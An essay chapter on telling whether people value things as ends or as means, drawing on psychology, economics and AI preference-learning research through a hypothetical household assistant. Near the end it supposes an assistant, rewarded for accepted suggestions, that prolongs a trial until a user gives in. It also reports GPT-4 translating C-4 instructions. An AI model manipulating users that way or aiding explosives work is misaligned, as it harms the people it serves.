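*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments in which people considered imaginary cases where someone duplicates an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. The cases varied in how the original and the duplicate came about. The results supported two explanations of why people value original artworks more than identical copies. One is that people see an original as a unique creative performance, which a copyist does not repeat. The other is that people feel an object gains some special quality from the artist's own hand, a belief psychologists call contagion. As the British Psychological Society notes in its digest of the research, a copy lacks both, however closely it resembles the original.

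In these stories the original and the copy look the same, so appearance cannot explain why people prefer the original. Price still could, because anyone who knows that dealers pay more for originals has a reason to prefer one, if only as an investment. *The Vanity of Small Differences* also raises doubt about whether people prefer originals for their history or simply because there is only one of each.

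The graffiti artist Banksy once did roughly the reverse of offering a substitute, by having a New York street vendor sell real Banksy canvases to passers-by who did not know who had made them. Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy* reports that the first sale took four hours, and that the buyer bargained two canvases down to half price and paid $30 for each. On the art market, each was worth at least $150,000. The buyer got the same paint on the same canvas as a collector would have, so nearly all of the market price depends on what people know about a picture's origin. But people walking past a stall are not collectors, and a collector who pays $150,000 may be hoping to sell for more. The sale therefore shows that a picture's origin affects its price, but not that anyone values that origin for its own sake.

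Pictures made by AI raise the same question, because they may look as good as a human artist's work but have no human maker. In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu offer a single explanation for why people prefer handmade things to machine-made ones and originals to duplicates. They think people value objects in which somebody has expressed something. If they are right, a flawless machine-made picture is a poor substitute for anyone who wants that expression, though it would work well for someone who only needs to cover part of a wall.

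### Buying prices and selling prices

Prices can show how replaceable a thing is to its owner. Economists compare the most people would pay to get something with the least they would accept to give it up, and the second figure is often much higher. If losses count about twice as much as gains, as Weijers supposed in explaining why people refuse the experience machine, this gap should appear for almost anything people own.

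In 1991 the economist Michael Hanemann gave a different explanation, which *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) described and tested. Hanemann showed that the gap can be anything from zero to infinity. The gap grows with the good's income elasticity (how strongly demand for the good rises as people get richer) and shrinks as other goods become better substitutes for the good.

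Suppose three people each have £100 and one unit of some good, and each would pay at most £50 for a second unit. Let x be a person's money and q the number of units they have. The formulas in the table give how well off each person is. The last column gives the least each would accept to give up the second unit if they had both units and £100.

| How well off the person is | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
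|---|---|---|
| x + 50q | £50 | £50 |
| x × q | £50 | £100 |
| −1/x − 0.02/q | £50 | No sum is enough |

For the first person, money replaces the good at a fixed rate. The third person scores −0.01 − 0.01 = −0.02 with £100 and two units. With only one unit, the term for the good is already −0.02, and the term for money is always negative, so no amount of money can bring the total back to −0.02. None of the three gives extra weight to what they already own, but a tester who saw only the prices might think the third has status quo bias.

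Shogren and colleagues tested the theory with 142 students at Iowa State University, some as buyers and others as sellers. In the first stage, buyers had $3 and a small piece of candy, and bid to exchange the candy for a full-sized candy bar. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, which gives people a reason to bid what the bar is worth to them. Sellers started with the bar and named a price for swapping it for the small piece. A computer picked one of the five rounds at random to count.

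In the first round, sellers asked for 51 cents on average and buyers offered 40. From the third round on, the two averages were within 3 cents of each other and close to 40 cents, about the difference in shop price between the two candies.

The second stage used a good with no close substitute. Buyers had $15 and a meal with the usual small risk of food poisoning, and they bid to exchange the meal for one screened so strictly that the risk was one in 100 million. Sellers again started with the better item. Everyone had to eat their meal before leaving with the money. After the tenth of twenty rounds, the students learned the actual risk and what the illness was like. Each session dealt with one of five germs or parasites. For three of the five, sellers in the last four rounds still asked for about three to five times what buyers offered. For *Salmonella*, for instance, sellers asked for an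 average of $1.62 and buyers offered an average of 55 cents. The averages were even further apart for the other two, but individual bids varied so much that the statistical evidence was weaker.

Someone may ask a high price for a thing because nothing else can replace it, but that does not make the thing an end. The students presumably wanted safe food as a means of avoiding illness, and it was hard to replace because health is hard to replace. Tenen makes the same point with the example of Candace's ring.

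Candy and food poisoning differ in many other ways, and people find it harder to put a price on tiny risks of illness. Shogren and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with coffee mugs. Kahneman and colleagues had found in 1990 that sellers asked for twice what buyers would pay for mugs, even after practice. There were 15 students in each group. In the first round, sellers asked for an average of $6.55 to exchange a university mug for a plain one, while buyers offered $2.37 for the opposite exchange. By the fourth round, sellers asked for $3.06 and buyers offered $2.90. Another group of sellers knew that they could buy as many university mugs as they liked just outside the door. They asked for $6.50 in the first round and $2.98 in the fourth.

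Hanemann's explanation does not fit the first round well. Close substitutes for the mugs were available outside the door from the start, but sellers still asked for nearly three times what buyers offered. The gap closed with practice, perhaps partly because the organisers posted the winning price after each round and people adjusted towards it. Shogren and Hayes (1997), in a reply published under the same title, report a critic's objection that the design did not rule out an endowment effect, in which owning a thing makes people want it more. A small effect might have persisted without being statistically detectable, which is a fair point about groups of 15. A tester who makes a person only one offer should expect first-round behaviour, which may exaggerate how much the person minds the exchange.

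### The same words from a person or a program

A comforting message can be copied even more exactly than a mug, since every word can be the same. Matan Rubin and colleagues used this in nine studies with more than 6,000 people, published in 2025. In the basic design, people described an emotional experience they had had and read a reply written by an AI system. The researchers told half of them that another participant had written it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that people consistently thought less of the replies when they believed AI had written them.

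People rate replies as moderately more empathetic if they think a human wrote them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated one of the studies with 272 people. They rated the empathy in the replies at 9.15 out of 10 on average if they thought a human had written them and 8.46 if they thought an AI had. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study.

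Few designs hold function constant so strictly, because the replies came from the same system and everyone waited 60 seconds for one. But a lower rating doesn't show that people would refuse an AI reply, and those who gave one 8 out of 10 might have been glad to have it.

Rubin and colleagues also varied the kind of empathy in the replies. When a reply showed that the writer understood the person's feelings, the label made almost no difference. When it expressed shared feelings or concern, people found it more empathic if they thought it came from a human. Readers can recognize understanding from the words alone, but concern is real only if the writer feels it. For many people, then, a kind message may be valuable partly as a sign that somebody cares, which the same message from a machine would not be.

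In another part of the research, people could get an AI reply at once or wait for a human one. Many chose to wait, expecting a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some people would wait just to have a human read what they had written, even without a reply.

People who expect a human to understand better doubt that the substitute works, and a good enough AI reply could remove that doubt. The people who would wait just for a human to read what they wrote are more interesting, because the quality of a reply cannot have been their reason. Nozick's point about the deceived man also applies to the feeling of being heard, which a sceptic can say is all they wanted.

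Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between replies from a human and replies from an AI, and told them truthfully which was which. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose a card from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI" and read a reply from that source. In the fourth study, they described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, knowing that they would later get real replies to two of them.

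| Situations | Participants | Choices that went to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined suffering, online participants | 152 | 57.1% |
| Imagined suffering, students | 196 | 57.8% |
| Imagined good and bad events, with the human replies chosen for quality | 195 | 62.1% |
| Their own lives | 148 | 58.4% |

In all four studies, people rated the AI replies higher than the human ones. The difference was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and 0.26 in the fourth. People still chose humans more often, even though the AI replies seemed to give them more of what they wanted from a reply. This suggests they also cared about something else.

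The preference was not strong, however. People chose the AI for about four replies in ten, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of them chose it most of the time. They also had to choose before seeing the reply, so some may have picked a human because they expected a better one. Wenger and colleagues add that a general distrust of algorithms could explain the result, even if people have no special attachment to human sympathy.

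The ratings in the fourth study are hard to compare, because people rated a human reply to one situation and an AI reply to another. If they took their more painful troubles to humans, the human replies were harder to write well. The humans were also strangers, and most people who want sympathy would presumably prefer it from a friend.

Some people who have used a chatbot for support object more to its not being human than to what it does. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a program for coping with stress, one participant disliked "the fact that it was not a real person". Another knew that the message was automated and still found it kind.

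### Jobs that people would keep for humans

*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about replacing people at work with AI. Each participant rated a sample from 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was in 2025 and then imagining an AI that did the job better than humans and at a lower cost.

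The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. If Friis and Riley had asked only the first question, Americans might have seemed loyal to human workers in 70 per cent of occupations. For two-fifths of these, resistance went away once people imagined a substitute that worked.

According to Friis and Riley's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), 12 per cent of occupations are off limits because people find automating them morally repugnant. On a scale from 1 to 7, the repugnance score was 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists and 2.17 for file clerks. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by the Chinese university SUFE, adds artists and funeral directors to the occupations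 that people want to keep human.

This does not show that people value human priests or painters as ends. Someone may object to a robot priest out of concern for the clergy who would lose their jobs, or for a congregation they do not belong to. Athletes, who scored 5.52, raise another difficulty. The survey's premise is that the machine does the job better, but a machine that outruns every sprinter does not do a sprinter's job better, because spectators come to see what human beings can do. For some jobs, human performance is the whole point, so a machine cannot be a functional substitute.

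That leaves about 30 per cent of occupations that people would not hand over even to a superior AI, but do not regard as off limits. They apparently include nuclear reactor operators and bakers. Even slight doubt that the AI is superior would be reason enough to refuse to let it run a reactor, but the reason for refusing to let it bake is less clear.

Riley warns that people may be less comfortable with automation "when it actually starts happening" than they are in a survey. First answers about unfamiliar exchanges can be unreliable. Sellers in Shogren's *Salmonella* sessions first asked for an average of $8,029 to eat the ordinary meal, though a few very large bids inflated this figure. By the end, when they had more practice and knew the risk, they asked for $1.62.

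People may also be stricter in what they say than in what they do. Therapists rank near the top of the repugnance list, yet Wenger's participants often chose to have an AI comfort them. These results aren't directly comparable, because Friis and Riley asked about handing over a whole occupation, whereas someone who lets a chatbot comfort them once can still see a human therapist later. When Friis and Riley asked about AI that helps human workers instead of replacing them, 94 per cent of people were in favour.

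### Companions and friends

The difference between adding a substitute and giving up the original also matters for AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, and about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship.

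These groups must overlap a great deal. Even if everyone without a strong in-person friendship had used an AI companion, they would make up only 7 of the 33 percentage points. The other 26 points, nearly four-fifths of companion users, would be people who had such a friendship. They accepted AI alongside a friend without anyone asking them to choose between the two.

Often no friend is available. The psychologist Desmond Ong points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that an AI will answer a text at two in the morning and keep replying for as long as one likes. A person who writes to it at that hour may be choosing it over lying awake rather than over a friend. A fair test would offer the AI and a friend at the same moment, as Wenger and colleagues did with strangers.

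Gault also reports that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Lonely people may turn to AI, or time with AI may replace time with other people, and we can't tell which from a single survey. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested for an effect of AI use by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI.

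The participants knew how long they were abstaining, and some may have expected a fortnight without AI to do them good. The effect on loneliness was also only moderately significant (p = 0.03) at the end of the two weeks. But the participants' own accounts suggest how it could have happened. Most of them (84.4 per cent) named productivity as their most frequent use of AI, and without AI they asked other people for help with the tasks they would have given it.

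Asking a colleague for help brings an answer and a little company. These users accepted AI's answers in place of a colleague's, but they also lost some of the company, and no one had offered them a substitute for that. An assistant that watched them switch to AI might have concluded that they had wanted only the answer.

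## How a series of substitutions could separate means from ends

An assistant could learn more by making several offers, chosen so that the rival explanations of a refusal predict different answers.

Suppose an AI assistant helps Leila run her household. She cooks from a handwritten notebook, which she says she keeps because it has her recipes in it. The assistant offers to copy the recipes to a tablet, where she could search them and adjust the quantities, and to recycle the notebook, but she refuses.

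### Six offers and what each view predicts

The tablet is a plain offer, a substitute that does the stated job slightly better. The assistant could reverse the offer by waiting until Leila has been cooking from the tablet and then offering her the notebook. It could make the two equally useful and let her choose after she has used each for half the time, as Rowland did with Boris's two lives. It could ask whether a stranger with a similar notebook should switch. It could offer her a small payment to exchange the notebook for a perfect copy, grease stains included. Or it could lend her the tablet for a month, wait until she agrees that it works, and then repeat the plain offer.

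The table gives the answer that each of the five views of refusal would lead one to expect.

| Offer | Further end | Status quo | History | Loyalty | No clear line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Could go either way |
| Reversed offer | Takes the notebook | Keeps the tablet | Takes the notebook | Keeps the tablet if she has always had it, but wants a recently lost notebook back | Depends on which she has come to enjoy |
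| Equal substitute | Notebook | No preference | Notebook | No preference | Varies with the wording |
| Choice for a stranger | "Keep it", if she thinks others share the end | "Switch" | "Keep it", if it has a past that matters to the stranger | "Keep it", if the stranger is attached to it | Varies with the wording |
| Perfect copy | Accepts, if she cares about what the notebook is like | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Varies with the wording |
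| Substitute already tried | Refuses | Refuses, but less firmly as the tablet becomes familiar | Refuses | Refuses, but less firmly as she grows attached to the tablet | May now prefer the tablet |

Nozick and Korsgaard relied on the plain offer, but it hardly separates the views. Offering the copy is the best test of whether Leila cares about the notebook's past or about something like the pleasure of leafing through handwritten pages. Habit and loyalty are the hardest to separate, because both depend on what she already has. To tell them apart, the assistant would need to see whether she asks for a recently lost notebook back, or whether she welcomes improvements to the notebook but refuses to replace it.

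The last column is the least useful because its view is compatible with almost any answer, which makes it hard to refute. But if that view is right, Leila's answers should be unstable, so the assistant could repeat an offer some weeks later in different words. If she gives the same answer each time, she probably has a settled preference, at least about this notebook.

A clean reversal is hard to arrange for something a person already owns. Leila can imagine that she has always cooked from a tablet, but then her answer has the same weaknesses as answers to a survey about the experience machine. If a builder packed the notebook away for a year while refitting the kitchen, the reversal would be real but imperfect, because she would remember using the notebook.

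### A worked update

The predictions in the table are only tendencies. To combine several answers, the assistant can give each explanation a probability and update it with Bayes' rule. After each answer, it multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of that answer if the explanation is true, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The assistant considers four explanations for Leila's refusal to replace her notebook with a tablet, and starts by giving each a probability of 1/4. She may value the notebook for its own sake, whether for its qualities or its history. She may be attached to the status quo. She may doubt that the tablet works. Or she may value the notebook only as a means, and have refused by accident or out of laziness. Leila refuses the plain offer, goes back to the notebook after starting on the tablet,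 and still refuses the tablet after a successful trial. Each cell gives the probability of her answer if that explanation is true, followed in brackets by the explanation's probability after the assistant accounts for that answer.

| Explanation | Refuses the plain offer | Goes back to the notebook | Still refuses after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | 0.9 (0.33) | 0.8 (0.55) | 0.9 (0.78) |
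| Status quo | 0.9 (0.33) | 0.1 (0.07) | 0.9 (0.10) |
| Doubt that it works | 0.8 (0.30) | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.2 (0.12) |
| Mere means | 0.1 (0.04) | 0.3 (0.02) | 0.1 (0.004) |

The first refusal nearly rules out the notebook being a mere means, but leaves the other three explanations about equally likely. Her return to the notebook is strong evidence against the status quo explanation, and the trial is evidence against the doubt explanation. The final-value explanation scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The scores for all four explanations total 0.828, so its share is about 0.78.

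Multiplying the chances assumes that the answers are independent once the explanation is fixed, but real answers often aren't. Suppose people who distrust a tablet enough to go back to a notebook are also hard to convince with a trial. Their chance of still refusing might be 0.7 instead of 0.2. For Leila, the probability of final value would then end at 0.61 and that of doubt at 0.31.

Repeating a question causes a similar error. If the assistant offers Leila the notebook three times in one afternoon and counts her answers as independent, the probability it assigns to final value rises to 0.92, though she may only be repeating herself. The assistant should treat the three answers as one, or space out the offers and vary the circumstances enough for her to reconsider.

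The list of explanations may also be incomplete. Leila might want the notebook only for a feeling of closeness to her mother that no other object gives her. Tenen's Candace is a similar case, since she would refuse every replacement for a ring she cares about only as a means. This explanation predicts all three of Leila's answers as well as final value does. If the assistant adds it to the list and starts all five explanations at a probability of 1/5, the new explanation and final value both end at 0.44, and repeating the three tests would never separate them. The assistant would need a different test, such as asking whether Leila would give up a little money so that the notebook survives in an archive she will never visit.

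### Changing the environment

Researchers in AI have worked out mathematical versions of several of these tests, mostly for agents in small simulated worlds. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a learner choose the environments in which it watches an agent. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from behaviour.)

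In one example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x, and the path happens to cross a square y. The agent may want only x, or it may pass through y because it likes y too. Moving the walls of the maze reveals that y is also rewarding. In a further maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.8 per step, and we ignore anything the agent collects on the way, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

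Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can design any environment can find the reward of every state to any desired precision, apart from the choice of units and zero point. The learner first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates each time, until it has found the best state and the worst. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state s permanently and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, then s is worth 0.7. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because the learner can test many states at once.

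These gambles resemble substitution tests in which the original has lost its usefulness. An agent that stays in s forever cannot use it to reach another state, so the only reason to choose s is its own reward.

Amin and Singh assume that a state has the same reward however the agent reached it. This rules out the misleading account of Alice, in which the reward for good health depended on what she had eaten, so their result does not contradict the earlier finding that no change to the menu could fully reveal why she eats vegetables. The assumption is reasonable for squares in a maze, but people often care how something came about. A medal is worth more to a runner who won it than to one who found it. A tester who assumes that history does not matter can identify a person's ends more easily, but will get some of them wrong.

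In a test on mazes of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With only one maze to learn from, even the best method got some square's reward wrong by more than 5. Using a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, effectively reduced this error. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach to a sequence of tasks, with the aim of applying what the learner finds to new ones.

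### Separating goals from beliefs

A person may turn down a tablet that works because they doubt it or because they want an end the tester did not suspect. Marklund and Van Roy show how a learner could recover what people want even when those people are wrong about the world. The learner uses Marklund and Van Roy's formula for choice, which includes the person's own estimate of the last state's value. It fits the rewards and the estimates separately, so a mistaken belief can affect the estimates without changing the rewards.

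They tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the robot could not pass through walls. The other thought a robot leaving one side would reappear on the opposite side, and so overrated the other corners. The two people chose differently between short paths, but the learner recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, far more than a person would answer about a notebook.

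Learning was faster when the two paths in a comparison ended in the same state. If both end in sT, the person's estimate cancels out:

[R(h) + V(sT)] − [R(h′) + V(sT)] = R(h) − R(h′),

where R(h) is the reward collected along path h. What remains is how much the person likes each path in itself. An equal substitute works in much the same way. If Alice believes that two dinners will leave her equally healthy, and still prefers the vegetables, then her preference concerns the dinners. But she has to believe it. Telling her that the ice cream is healthy does not make the estimates cancel if she privately thinks it will rot her teeth.

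### Cutting a thing off from its effects

One way to find out whether something is only a means is to stop it from leading to anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a formal test and illustrates it with a mouse on three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

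Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times in four, going left becomes the better choice. Once the mouse has learned this, it changes its behaviour, which shows that it responds to facts about its position. To test whether it wants a position for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to cheese. The cheese leads to nothing further in this model, so a mouse that still adjusts when the cheese moves wants the cheese as an end.

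The equivalent question for Leila is whether she would still mind the notebook getting damp if she had given up cooking and nobody else would ever use it. This goes further than offering the tablet because it removes the notebook's effects instead of supplying one of them another way, so the assistant does not need to have named the right benefit.

The test would wrongly classify Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan as a mere means, because its owner loves it only while it is useful. The guarantees in Kenton and colleagues' paper also hold only for agents that know about each change and always maximise expected utility. A person who keeps reaching for the notebook out of habit would violate that assumption.

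*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises two further objections to the 2022 method. The method can find an agent in one diagram and none in another diagram of essentially the same situation, depending on whether the modeller included extra variables for how things work. It also assumes that some variables in the diagram already represent what the agent wants. If an assistant's diagram of Leila's kitchen included recipes and meals but not her mother, the assistant could run every possible test on those variables without discovering why the notebook matters. The 2024 paper replaces the yes-or-no verdict about agency with a continuous measure, which suits people whose motives are a matter of degree.

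### Guaranteeing the outcome

A plain offer guarantees an outcome whatever the person does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses such guarantees to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

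Guaranteeing an outcome identifies means as well as ends. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the coffee, but it also intends to get beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there. Cutting off the path from beans to coffee would separate the two, because a robot that wanted only coffee would then no longer want beans. The assistant therefore needs a guarantee to find out which outcomes matter to Leila at all, and a cut-off to find out which of them matter apart from what they lead to.

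People often have several reasons for an action, so guaranteeing the benefit behind only one of them may not change what they do. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she can get one benefit without donating, keeping her money is worth 4, and she still donates. If she can get two, keeping it is worth 8, and she stops. A tester who offered substitutes one at a time would see her donate all three times and might suspect she had some further end. Offering two together would show that the three benefits were enough to explain why she kept donating.

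Ward and colleagues also apply the method to AI systems, whose goals an observer may not know. One program had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so the coin was not its goal. A program trained with coins in many places changed course to reach the coin.

Their experiments with GPT-4, a language model, show how a guarantee can mislead. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence may have drawn attention to what the text was about, or made avoiding harm weigh more heavily against being helpful. Either is more likely than what the definition literally implies, which is that the model had been trying to teach the user to make explosives and stopped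 because the user already knew. A guarantee given in words always carries other information, and that information may be what changes people's behavior too.

### What no amount of behaviour can settle

All these methods assume something about how wants turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why they have to. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for whatever turns wants into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The behaviour, π, is then

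π = p(R).

An observer sees only π. Even if the observer knows what Leila would do in every possible situation, many pairs of planner p and reward function R fit equally well, because for any reward function, some planner produces exactly her behaviour. She may love the notebook and choose sensibly, hate it and always choose what she likes least, or want nothing and have a planner that makes her keep the notebook regardless of what she wants.

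More environments do not help, because an irrational person can be irrational in all of them. Amin and Singh avoid the problem only by assuming that the agent always behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that if an assistant cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible.

Choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists routinely do, gives little reason to reject the theory that Leila hates the notebook and always does the opposite of what she wants, though that theory seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing the signs of both p and R adds very little to the program, so this theory is almost as simple as the theory that she loves the notebook. The theory that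 she wants nothing is among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a human being is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

The worked update avoided this difficulty by using invented numbers. The assistant assumed that someone who values a notebook for its own sake would go back to it eight times out of ten. A tester who thought Leila always chose what she liked least would assume different probabilities and draw the opposite conclusion from the same answers. Asking her does not solve the problem, because her answers are behaviour too, and the assistant has to assume she mostly means what she says.

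Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People rely on them whenever they judge what someone else wants, and often reach the same conclusion. Few would dispute the assumption that Leila is not systematically perverse. The assumption that her attachment to the notebook is a mistake is much more contentious, as the dispute over status quo bias shows. An assistant can reasonably make the first assumption and leave the second open.

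### Values and surface features

Language models now have to make such judgements about their users from a few choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models learn a person's values or features that happen to accompany them. In its example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that noticed only the specialty would steer the patient away from a doctor in another field who explained things just as well.

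The benchmark creates such coincidences deliberately. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always picks, for example, an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict whether the user would pick an agent that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the style. Each model answered 12,000 questions set in areas such as healthcare, finance and education.

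| Instructions to the model | Average score over nine models |
|---|---|
| Predict the user's choice | 0.30 |
| Reason step by step first | 0.25 |
| Generalise from the underlying value | 0.33 |

With the basic instructions, the nine models scored between 0.23 and 0.40, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Giving them more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning step by step lowered their scores, which may be because they often mentioned the surface features when they did so. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in inferring a value from a pattern of choices.

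A low score does not necessarily mean that a model is wrong, however, because value and style predict the user's earlier choices equally well, and a user might care more about style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a model need not always predict the choice that fits the value, and think that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores. In one of their checks, people picked the expected option 91 per cent of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred, so the result does not show how well people would do at the models' task. The newest model tested, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

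"Deep" also means something different here from "final". Ashkinaze and colleagues follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in treating deep values as desires that people want to have on reflection. A person may enjoy formal prose for its own sake and want security only for what it makes possible. The benchmark therefore tests a related skill, but its method would carry over. An experimenter could pair an end with a means in the first set of choices and separate them in the second. An assistant could also offer the user one of the separated choices, which the benchmark does not allow, and learn from the answer what forty of the paired choices could not show.

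### The cost of treating an end as a means

Marklund and colleagues studied what happens when an AI system treats a means as an end. The opposite error, treating an end as a means, can do less harm. With the earlier numbers, an assistant that serves the healthier ice cream to the Alice who loves vegetables leaves her 8 − 5 = 3 worse off per dinner. An assistant that keeps serving vegetables to the Alice who cares only about her health leaves her 14 − 8 = 6 worse off. Either Alice can complain, and the assistant can change the menu the next day.

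Leila's notebook is different because the assistant proposed to recycle it. An assistant that measured only how quickly she found her recipes would record the loss of the notebook as an improvement and would find no reason in its measurements to stop.

Let q be the probability that the notebook is an end for her, g what she gains from the change if it is not, and L what she loses if it is. Discarding the notebook is worthwhile on average only if

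(1 − q) × g > q × L, or equivalently q < g/(g + L).

If she would gain 1 from a tidier kitchen and lose 50 from losing the notebook, q must be below 1/51, or about 0.02. If she puts the notebook in a drawer instead, and the worst outcome is an irritating week that counts as a loss of 1, q need only be below 0.5.

With the invented chances from the worked update, Leila would have to choose the tablet three times before the probability of final value fell below the 0.02 limit. The chance of her accepting the plain offer was 0.1 under final value, 0.1 under the status quo, 0.2 under doubt and 0.9 under a mere means, so accepting it would have lowered the probability of final value to about 0.08. Keeping the tablet when the assistant offered her the notebook would have lowered it to 0.024, and accepting the tablet again at the end of the trial would have lowered it to about 0.003. One acceptance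 would therefore justify putting the notebook in a drawer, but not throwing it away.

In the actual series, Leila's first refusal was enough reason to keep the notebook, since it left final value at 0.33. The later tests would have helped explain her refusal without changing what the assistant should do. An assistant that weighed consequences in this way would often stop testing early. It could also ask her whether she wants the notebook thrown out. If she understands the question and says yes, the assistant should normally accept her answer.

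### Tests that change what they measure

A series of offers may alter the preference it is meant to reveal. Kruglanski and colleagues found that describing other means to a goal can weaken people's commitment to the means they already have. A month with the tablet may remove Leila's doubts, but she may also get used to the search function, stop turning the notebook's pages, and no longer care much about it. The assistant would then conclude that the notebook had been a means all along, when she had valued it for its own sake until the trial.

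An assistant that serves many households could estimate this effect by asking everyone how much their notebook matters to them, lending tablets to a randomly chosen half, and asking everyone again before the other half get theirs. If the people with tablets now care less about their notebooks than those still waiting, the trial has probably changed their preferences or corrected a mistaken idea of what they wanted. Asking whether they regret the change may help separate these possibilities, though someone whose preferences changed may not regret it.

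For one household, the order of the tests matters. Questions about a stranger or an imagined copy will probably disturb Leila's attachment less than a month's trial, so they should come first. She may also have gone without the notebook before, on holiday for instance, and how she behaved then is evidence that puts no further burden on her.

The greater danger is an assistant that gains from a particular answer. If its developers count accepted suggestions as successes, it will score better by extending the trial until Leila gives in. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining this kind of manipulation as an AI system pushing a person into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function very badly. But applying that definition requires knowing the person's reward function, which is what the tests were meant to find out. A practical safeguard is to tell Leila what the trial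 is for, leave the notebook on its shelf, and let her end the loan whenever she likes.
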